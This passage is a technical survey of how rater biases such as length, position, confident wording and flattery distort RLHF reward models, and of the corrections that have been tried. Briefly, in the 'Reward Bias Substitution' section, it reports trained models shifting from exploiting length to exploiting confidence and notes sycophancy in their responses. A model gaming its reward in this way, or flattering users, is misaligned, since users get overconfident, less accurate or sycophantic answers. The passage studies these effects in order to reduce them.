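*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 21 simulated raters who compared restaurants and whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Its algorithm queried whichever rater it predicted would be most informative, and learned the reward more accurately than an algorithm that always queried the most reliable rater. It first queried reliable raters to learn which restaurants were better, then noisier ones to learn by how much. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*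 extends this method of choosing raters to those who also differ in expertise and cost.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model of raters does not account for systematic biases. When most raters share a bias, giving each rater a separate β can even make the result worse.

In a hypothetical example, three raters each have a true β of 1. Two of them add 2 to the longer answer's score, while the third judges only quality. The longer answer is better by 1 in half the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half. With unlimited data and β fixed at 1 for everyone, the reward model gives the longer answer a lead of 0.31 even in the pairs where it is worse.

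If each rater has a separate β and the two biased raters' β stays at 1, the third rater's β falls to about 0.2 because that rater often disagrees with them. The worse answer's lead then grows to 0.86, because the method now gives little weight to the only unbiased rater.

Some methods also let β become negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust parameter that plays the role of β. A negative value reverses the rater's choices, so the method can learn from someone who reliably picks the worse option. On simulated robot tasks, the method performed almost as well as training on uncorrupted feedback.

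However, the method identifies the reliable raters only when they are in the majority. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust parameter leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show which group is right. Hosseini and colleagues point out that raters of language models may legitimately want different things, such as short or detailed answers, while robot tasks usually have a more standard goal. A method that reverses the minority's choices could therefore treat a difference in taste as sabotage.

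### Expertise and difficulty

A doctor may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly, so a single β per rater is still too simple. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the rater and the pair. They simulated four teachers, each reliable about a different part of a task.

| Who judged each pair | Average reward, balancing a pole | Average reward, walking |
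|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 | 259 |
| The teacher with the highest β for that pair | 756 | 890 |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results for balancing a pole varied widely. The researchers also gave the algorithm each teacher's exact areas of expertise, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible with real people.

Even the best available teacher sometimes knew little about a pair. When the researchers also steered the algorithm away from pairs that no teacher understood well, the average rewards rose slightly, to 794 and 939.

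Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley-Terry model according to how well they expect a rater's feedback to match the rater's true preferences. According to Horter and colleagues, such work estimates difficulty from signals such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, Singhal and colleagues found that their preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods.

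A β that depends only on difficulty can have this effect because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. In the earlier example of confident wording, raters chose a correct but hesitant answer over a wrong but confident one 95.3% of the time on easy questions and 35.4% on hard ones. If both kinds of question are equally common and the reward model learns a single rule for them, it scores the correct answer 0.63 higher than the wrong one. Lowering β to 0.1 for the hard questions raises this difference to 2.6, because the model then learns mostly from the easy questions.

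That helps only if the reward model can use what it learned on easy questions to score correct answers higher on hard ones. If it learns a separate rule for hard questions, a low β makes its error larger. The correct answer wins only 35.4% of hard comparisons, and to fit that rate with β = 0.1, the model would have to score the wrong answer higher by 6. A developer can avoid inflating the gap by leaving β at 1 and multiplying the loss for hard pairs by 0.1, but the wrong answer would still score higher by 0.6.

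Difficulty is also hard to measure. A rater may spend little time on a pair because it is easy or because they aren't trying, and in the Setswana labels, time spent was a poor predictor of disagreement.

Disagreement between raters is another possible sign that a comparison is difficult. Huang, Zong and colleagues object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that existing methods usually treat pairs on which raters disagree the same as unanimous ones. But raters who share a bias also agree, so a developer who trusts agreement can give extra weight to the raters' mistakes.

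### Weighting each label by the answer it favours

Horter and colleagues let β depend on which answer the rater chose. In the Linda problem, a label for "bank teller" would get a high β, and a label for the less probable "feminist bank teller" would get a low one. A rater who avoids a tempting mistake therefore has more influence than one who makes it, even on the same question.

For each label, an AI judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

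β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The logistic function is the same as the sigmoid. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around that point.

Take a question with three labels for the biased answer and one for the sound answer, and let k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the judge gives the biased answer a D of 0.8 and the sound one 0.2, then

- each biased label gets a β of logistic(−3), or 0.05
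- the sound label gets a β of logistic(3), or 0.95.

At first, the labels pull on the scores in proportion to β. The three biased labels have a combined pull of only 0.14, so the sound label wins despite being outnumbered. If the judge is less certain, the majority still wins:

| Judge's estimate of D for the biased and sound answers | Combined β of the three biased labels | β of the sound label | Sound answer's final lead |
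|---|---|---|---|
| None (β fixed at 1) | 3 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.73 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 2.6 |

The sound label can overturn a three-to-one majority only if its β is more than three times that of each biased label. A steeper formula makes this easier. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. These settings would give β values of about 0.0025 and 0.5 in the middle row, which would easily reverse the majority. They chose the values that best separated correct answers from biased ones on a validation set.

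### What happened in the experiments

The larger dataset, CogBias, contains about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. The researchers simulated all the raters. For each training question, they created three labels favoring the biased answer and one favoring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

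Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced its accuracy to 1.8%, while training with a β for each label raised it to 67.6%.

| Correct labels to biased labels | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

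A quarter of the labels in the middle row were correct, but the model trained with a fixed β was right far less often. Training enlarged the bias, as in the egg example. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 worked no better than fixing it at 1, as we should expect, since this only changes the scale.

The improvement didn't noticeably harm the model's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training also raised the share of correct answers from 45.8% to 60.0% in a second model, Qwen3-8B.

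The results depended heavily on how well the judge could identify the biased answer. For the 21 types of bias where it did so more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point.

For each type of bias, the researchers also checked the judge against 20 annotated examples and reversed its scores if it tended to choose the wrong direction. After this calibration, its overall accuracy on new questions was 82.2%.

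In another test, Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average benefit when the judge was right remained larger than the average damage when it was wrong. But they calculated this from the values of β and didn't train new models. A small average benefit also may not be enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

### Where the correction comes from

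The judge can reverse a shared bias because it adds information that the votes don't contain. A β that depends only on the rater, the pair or both can't reverse the bias for a single pair of answers.

If every rater is more likely to choose a padded answer than a better short one, a reward model that scores the short answer at least as highly will wrongly predict that each rater chooses it at least half the time. Fitting the model to any rater's labels therefore lowers the short answer's score relative to the padded one's. A positive β changes the size of this effect but not its direction, so training continues to lower the short answer's relative score until the padded answer scores higher.

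A β that depends on the choice can reduce the weight of votes for the padded answer without affecting votes for the short one. But the developer must first decide which votes should count less, and that requires some idea of which answer is better.

An experiment by Horter and colleagues supports this argument. They used a smaller set of 205 questions about eight biases, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the judge, identified the biased answer 98% of the time. The trained model answered 9.9% of the test questions correctly with β fixed at 1, and 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer. When the researchers kept the judge's rating of how likely the question was to provoke a bias but gave both answers the same value of D, accuracy was only 9.4%. The test set had only 21 questions, but the difference is very large.

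A separate weight for each label isn't enough if the weights come from the same votes. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the data and the raters' apparent reliability to estimate the probability that each label is correct, then gives less weight to labels that are less likely to be correct.

Suppose 57.4% of raters choose the padded egg answer, and a simple version of this approach assumes that each rater is right 80% of the time. It starts by giving the padded answer a 57.4% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, a vote for the padded answer is then 84% likely to be correct, compared with 75% for a vote for the short answer. Weighting the votes by these figures raises the padded answer's share to 60%. The method works well against occasional slips, but here it treats the better judgments, the votes for the short answer, as more likely to be mistakes.

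In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues take a related approach. They model the chance that a label is the reverse of what the rater really prefers, allowing that chance to vary from pair to pair.

If 20% of the labels for the egg question were flipped at random, the short answer's 42.6% of the votes would imply a true share of (0.426 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2), or 38%. Correcting for flips would make the padded answer look even better. Assuming that 60% of the labels were flipped would give the short answer 87%, but the developer couldn't tell from the votes alone that most of them were wrong.

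### What the judge replaces

If the judge can tell which of two answers is biased, it has more or less identified the right one, so the developer may not need raters at all. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but those comparisons can't show how much the labels added to the judge's verdicts. A useful test would be to train one model on the weighted labels and another on the judge's choices alone.

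Labels could still be useful when the judge can detect one kind of mistake but can't assess everything else that makes an answer good. For example, it might detect that flattery swayed a rater but be worse than the rater at judging what makes a cover letter persuasive.

The judge also determines what counts as a mistake, so it introduces some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. Horter and colleagues recognise that using a language model to reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

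That defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability, but less so for a matter of taste such as length. The judge might also favour long answers, and would then give padded answers a low D and strengthen the bias.

### The five biases under each kind of β

Position bias is the easiest bias for a variable β to handle. If the software shows answers in random order, a rater who nearly always picks the left one looks like a rater who guesses, so fitting a separate β for each rater gives that person little influence.

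Fatigue is harder to model because the same rater may judge one pair while fresh and another while tired. A developer who records the time of each judgment can lower β for judgments made late in a session. This reduces the influence of hasty labels, but also of careful labels from raters who weren't tired.

The table assumes that β is positive and that the per-label version uses an outside judge.

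| Bias | Fixed β | β for each rater | β for each pair | β for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | Misses the direction of the bias | Misses it if most raters share it, and may discount those who don't | Helps only if raters rely less on length in some pairs | Can reverse it, if the judge can tell padding from useful detail |
| Position | Treats it as noise if the order is random | Discounts raters who mostly pick one side | Can discount close pairs, but also loses their useful votes | Can discount choices of the favoured side, though random order already protects the ranking |
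| Confident wording | Misses the direction of the bias | Can favour experts, but only if most raters aren't misled | Can discount questions that are hard to check, but can't make the correct answer win them | Can reverse it, if the judge knows which answer is correct |
| Agreement and flattery | Misses the direction of the bias | Misses it if most raters share the false belief or the taste for flattery | Can discount prompts with doubtful claims, but also discounts votes for corrections | Can reverse it, if the judge knows whether the user is right |
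| Fatigue and drift | Averages over the whole session | Averages each rater's good and bad hours | Misses it unless β also depends on the time of the judgment | Can catch a biased choice, but not a change in standards that the judge considers reasonable |

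## Correcting the data and the reward model

A developer can estimate how far a bias shifts the votes and subtract that amount, instead of changing how much each vote counts. The developer can apply this correction in the analysis of the votes, in the reward model, or in the pairs that the reward model learns from.

### Style control on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes and ranks chatbots by the strengths it estimates. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes a correction for length and formatting called style control. It adds a term for each of four differences between the answers:

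P(A over B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two chatbots. The z values measure how much longer A's answer is than B's, and how many more headings, lists and bold phrases it contains. The g coefficients measure how strongly each difference affects the vote. Together, these four terms act like the length bonus in the egg example. Fitting the model estimates the strengths and coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks the chatbots by strength alone.

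The raw difference in length would be misleading, because 20 extra tokens hardly change a 500-token answer but double a 20-token one. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, which gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. It does the same for the number of headings, lists and bold passages, then rescales all four measures so that their coefficients are comparable.

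### What the coefficients mean

LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of style features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two equally strong chatbots, A and B, use the same formatting, but A's answer is one unit longer on the rescaled measure. A then wins sigmoid(0.249), or 56.2%, of the time. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a length difference of this size is ordinary. If A instead has a one-unit advantage in lists, it wins only 50.8% of the time.

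Arena reports strengths on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so 0.249 is about 43 points. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, lists 200 models with scores from 953 to 1,528, or about 3 points apart on average. A chatbot that consistently wrote longer answers could therefore overtake many rivals.

The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the model excludes length and 0.031 when it includes it. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so without a length term, the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. The length coefficient may likewise include the effect of something that LMSYS didn't measure.

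Style control moved several well-known models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first throughout. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

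### Tone and emoji

In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. With the extra terms, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors had asked for harsh replies, with prompts such as "Roast me". For those visitors, harshness was part of a good answer. A fixed coefficient for each tone applies the same correction whether or not the visitor asked for an insult.

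### The method in 2026

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. LLM Reference lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of the text leaderboard in late October 2026. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April, links to the public code for the rankings. The company, then called LMArena, released that code so that others could inspect and reuse it.

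The default version of style control may not correct for tone. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of votes from 2025, mentions only token and Markdown counts as inputs. It also reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time.

Style corrections don't apply equally well to every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently. It made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

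In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to several of its leaderboards. It had begun turning 10% of one-to-one chats into comparisons, and found that visitors there favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The new terms estimate and remove both advantages.

The company advantage may partly reflect better answers. LMArena had already found that Gemini models did better in later turns when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. The advantage depends on which company's model wrote the earlier replies, so removing it from a general ranking still makes sense. But the advantage is useful information for a developer choosing which model should continue a particular conversation.

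### Removing length from a reward model

A leaderboard can rank chatbots without the style terms, but an ordinary reward model's score includes any length bonus. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount for each token, which works properly only if the bonus grows linearly with length.

For example, suppose the bonus grows by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops. Subtracting 0.01 per token cancels the bonus of a 100-token answer. But a 400-token answer loses 4 points after gaining only 1, so it ends up 3 points behind an equally good short answer.

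Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the bonus before removing it. Their method has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model.
2. They train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from the number of tokens alone. It can therefore learn only the part of the score that follows length.
3. They continue training the reward model with two goals: matching the raters' choices and making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns training, switching every eight steps.

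The learned curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would have fit poorly.

Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the reward models on pairs from Anthropic's human-labelled HH dataset. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice.

| Reward model | Chosen response was longer | Chosen response was shorter | All pairs |
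|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

When raters had chosen the shorter response, the ordinary Gemma model was right less than half the time. The correction made both models more balanced with little effect on overall accuracy. But we can't tell from these figures whether the scores moved closer to latent quality, because the raters who supplied the labels may have had a length bias.

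Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained chatbots on the new labels. With the corrected reward model, the Qwen chatbot's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. GPT-4 also judged them somewhat better after an adjustment for length, but that doesn't show that people would prefer them.

The researchers acknowledge that people may value the explanation and evidence that make an answer longer. If so, removing all correlation between score and length goes too far.

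### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

Another correction changes the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models, which include reward models and AI judges, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. To retrain the reward models, they took existing pairs in which neither response showed a particular bias, such as heavy use of jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the bias, and the chosen response stayed the same. The retraining data therefore included new examples in which the response with jargon, padding or flattery lost.

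Nobody judged these new pairs, so the method assumes that the rewrite doesn't make the rejected response better than the chosen one. This assumption is reasonable for empty padding, but a longer rewrite might add a useful fact. The reward model would then learn to reject a better answer.

Retraining the reward models reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, a fall of 6.9 percentage points. The improvement was uneven:

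| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the biased version | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, and the three judges for vagueness were the researchers. The effects on the other three features could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results on lists and flattery to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training them against these features moved them further from human choices.

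The human verdicts on length were also noisy. The researchers' agreement figures imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, whereas three people tossing coins would agree on about 22. Another three raters might have produced a different majority on many pairs, so even an excellent reward model would often have disagreed with the recorded majorities.

### How much of the bias comes from the reward model

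Overall, the reward models favoured wordiness and jargon much more often than people did. The human majority favoured the wordier answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models favoured it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. After the researchers retrained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the wordier answer 45.2% of the time and the one with more jargon about 23% of the time.

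Part of the bias seems to arise in the reward model, and a developer can remove that part without overruling human judgments. Once the reward model matches those judgments, any further correction overrules them and needs some other standard of quality. However, some of the reward models' bias may have come from AI labels in their training data.

Ordinary datasets can make a reward model look more biased than it is. In the test data used by Zhao and colleagues, raters chose the longer response 58% of the time, while the accuracy figures imply that the ordinary Gemma model scored it higher in about 69% of pairs. A gap like this can arise even if the model doesn't exaggerate the raters' preference, because a reward model always favours whichever response it scores higher. If raters had a 58% chance of choosing the longer response in every pair, a perfect model of those raters would score it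 higher every time. This effect can't explain the results on padding and jargon, where the human majority usually preferred the plain version and the models favoured the other version much more often than people did.

### When longer answers really are better

LMSYS warns that its length coefficient may partly reflect real differences in quality. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, so removing the whole association with length would penalise good explanations.

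Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a long answer to each question. The long answer is better by 0.2 on simple questions and by 1.2 on complex ones, and the two types of question are equally common. Raters also favor the long answer by an extra 0.3 because of its length. A reward model that matches their choices scores the long answer higher by 0.5 on simple questions and by 1.5 on complex ones.

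Long answers lead by 1.0 on average. To make the scores uncorrelated with length, the developer has to subtract the full 1.0 from every long answer's score, although the bias is only 0.3. The last column assumes a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a policy that initially gives each answer half the time.

| Amount subtracted from long answers | Lead on simple questions | Lead on complex questions | Policy gives the long answer to a simple question |
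|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 99.3% |
| 0.3 (the real bias) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 88.1% |
| 1.0 (no correlation with length) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7% |

Full correction makes the policy give the worse answer to almost every simple question. Leaving the bias uncorrected would have done less harm here, because the long answer was always better.

The votes show only the combined leads of 0.5 and 1.5, but the filler test described earlier could measure the bias separately. In this example, raters would choose the padded version 57.4% of the time, which is sigmoid(0.3). LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

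### Biases that are hard to measure

These corrections work only on biases that someone has identified and can measure. A program can count tokens and headings, but a person or an AI classifier has to judge tone, and their mistakes affect the correction.

Sycophancy is harder still to correct, because a coefficient for agreement would also penalise answers that agree with users who are right. Avoiding this would require knowing which users are right, and a developer who knew that could often label the better answer directly.

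### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Two biases can also offset each other. Suppose a caveat makes an answer 20 tokens longer. The reward model adds 0.4 for the extra length but subtracts 0.3 because the answer sounds less sure, so the version with the caveat scores 0.1 higher. If the policy initially includes the caveat half the time and η is 0.1, training raises that share to 73%.

Now the developer removes the length bonus. The version with the caveat scores 0.3 lower than the one without it, and the policy includes the caveat only 5% of the time. The correction removed the length bias as intended, but that bias no longer offsets the preference for confident wording.

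*Reward Bias Substitution* tests this risk by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with a public reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated the training four times at each setting. They measured the model's accuracy and its stated confidence.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
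| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

The researchers conclude that training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. But the rise in stated confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. A model trained to be brief may also have too few words to work out an answer, which could explain some of that fall without a shift to exploiting confidence.

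A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. An AI judge assessed whether each response took the person's side, and those that did were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

### Why a fixed test can miss the damage

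Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, to see whether its scores still correlate with length and whether it still picks the better response. A reward model that passes may behave differently on the responses the policy writes after training, which will differ from those in the set.

*Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes six possible results by what happens to quality and to other biases after training:

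| Quality after training | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Harmless substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers prove that a fixed test can't reliably distinguish success, overcorrection and substitution, even if it includes the true quality of every response. They construct cases where the reward model, correction and test results are the same, but training leads to different outcomes because the starting policies differ. In the caveat example, removing the length bonus can't make caveats rarer if the starting policy never adds them, but caveats almost disappear if the policy adds them half the time. A test on responses from some other source would give the same result in both cases.

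The researchers also retested a published length correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to give shorter ones higher scores. For three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

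The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters in training, because the policy chooses between responses to the same prompt. On a set of mathematics problems, the corrected models favoured longer responses instead. When the researchers used these models to pick the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one model.

### Testing what the trained model does

The proposed remedy is a better test, in which researchers use the corrected reward model to train a policy briefly, or to select the best of several responses, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected model. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating this with at least two starting policies and measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

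It also recommends reporting how much the correction changes the scale of the scores. Smaller score differences make training gentler, and a developer might otherwise credit the correction with an improvement that came from the gentler training.

The researchers surveyed 30 published works, and none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two where the researchers found the drop in their own retests. Another twelve reported better quality after training but didn't measure enough of the other biases to rule out side effects.

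The counterfactual method has a similar gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that retraining hardly changed overall accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test of reward models. But they didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models, so a new bias could still appear at that stage.

The recommended test can't rule out a shift to a bias that nobody measured. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality. TriviaQA has an answer key, but researchers would again have to ask people whether a correction improved a chatbot's poems or advice.

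## Changing the interface and the question

A developer has to know how large a bias is to correct it after raters vote. Keeping the bias out of the votes may be easier, because the developer chooses which pairs raters see, what appears on the screen and what question they answer.

### Order, ties and length

Randomizing the order in which the two texts appear is the standard protection against position bias, and it costs almost nothing. Repeating some comparisons with the order swapped measures how much position bias remains. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of the comparisons, which adds about 10% to the cost of labelling.

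Survey researchers use similar precautions. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), which is about AI annotators, describes how surveys shuffle the options and questions, and sometimes repeat a question in reversed form. For two chatbot answers, the reversed question would be "Which answer is worse?" A rater who always clicks on the left would call the same answer both better and worse. But a rater who likes long answers would pass this test, because they would call the long answer better and the short one worse.

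Tie and "no opinion" options are both meant to stop raters from inventing a preference, but they cover different cases. A rater who finds two poems equally good should declare a tie, while one who can't read the programming language in either answer has no opinion. If the rater has to choose, as in HelpSteer2, the answers' position or length may decide the vote in both cases.

Suppose 40% of raters have a view about a pair of answers, and 70% of them prefer the short one. The other 60% have no view, and 65% of them pick the long answer because it looks more thorough. The short answer gets 49% of the votes and loses. If the raters without a view could say so instead of choosing, the short answer would win with 70% of the remaining votes.

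According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, this problem mostly affects open-ended or value-laden judgments, and even sophisticated people may lack a stable opinion on a question they haven't considered before. So hiring experts wouldn't remove the problem. However, a bored rater can also choose a "no opinion" option to finish sooner. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) tell raters to use the tie option "very, very rarely".

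To limit length bias, a developer can show raters only answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues found that this can greatly reduce the penalty for concise answers. But a reward model trained only on matched pairs learns nothing directly about when extra detail is worth reading, and it will still score long and short answers differently based on whatever it learned elsewhere. The developer therefore also needs some pairs of unequal length in which someone has checked whether the extra text adds anything.

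### Scores or comparisons

Raters can also score each answer separately. A flattering answer might then benefit less from contrast with a blunt one, but raters would lose a useful point of reference.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to score a small language model's answers from 1 to 7. They also collected choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. To compare the formats, they converted the scores into choices, so a 5 and a 4 counted as a vote for the answer that scored 5.

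| Result for 500 pairs judged by people | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree in about 60% of cases, but in most of these only one format gave a tie. Some of the disagreement is also ordinary disagreement between people. When the researchers compared one person's pairwise choice with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% agreement between the two formats. The comparison is rough because pooled labels are less noisy than single ones, but changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the rater.

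Scoring answers separately produced more ties than comparing them, 40.8% against 30.9%. People gave many answers the top score of 7, and a comparison can still separate two answers that would both get a 7. The usual training method can't use ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training on comparisons.

The experiment doesn't show which format is less biased. According to the paper's abstract, people scored denser answers higher but put accuracy first when comparing. But in its worked example, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring them marked the denser one down. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length.

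The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained system's win rate against a reference model was 11.2 points higher than the original model's, and the score-trained system's was 5.3 points higher. When people scored answers instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained system and about 5 for the score-trained system. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

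AI judges seem to be less biased when they score answers separately than when they compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added confident wording, padding or flattery to answers that AI judges had previously rejected. The judges switched to the altered answer about 35% of the time when comparing and 9% of the time when scoring separately. This isn't evidence about human raters, but researchers could run the same test on people.

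### Highlighted differences, sources and reasons

Long answers are hard to compare because the rater has to remember one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that breaks both answers into short claims. GPT-4 extracts the claims, and another model estimates how relevant each one is to the user's question. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that raters can sort the claims by relevance, or hide them and read only the full text.

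In a test with 160 people, each participant judged five pairs on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF. Their choices matched the human labels in Anthropic's HH dataset 61.6% of the time on the ordinary screen and 66.3% of the time with DxHF. Among people who were less than fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, which costs about 6p at the study's rate of £6 per half hour.

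If every pair were equally hard and raters made independent errors, this increase in accuracy would roughly halve the number of votes a developer needs for a given level of confidence. Ignoring the cost of running the AI models, DxHF would then save money whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds.

But the study used only ten pairs, and it measured accuracy as agreement with earlier crowd workers. If those workers were biased, an interface that helps people agree with them could make the labels worse. The researchers also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the test can't show whether DxHF reduces length bias. Paler text might make padding less impressive, but a longer answer also produces a longer list of claims. Shi and colleagues say the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Some participants found it distracting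 for simple questions.

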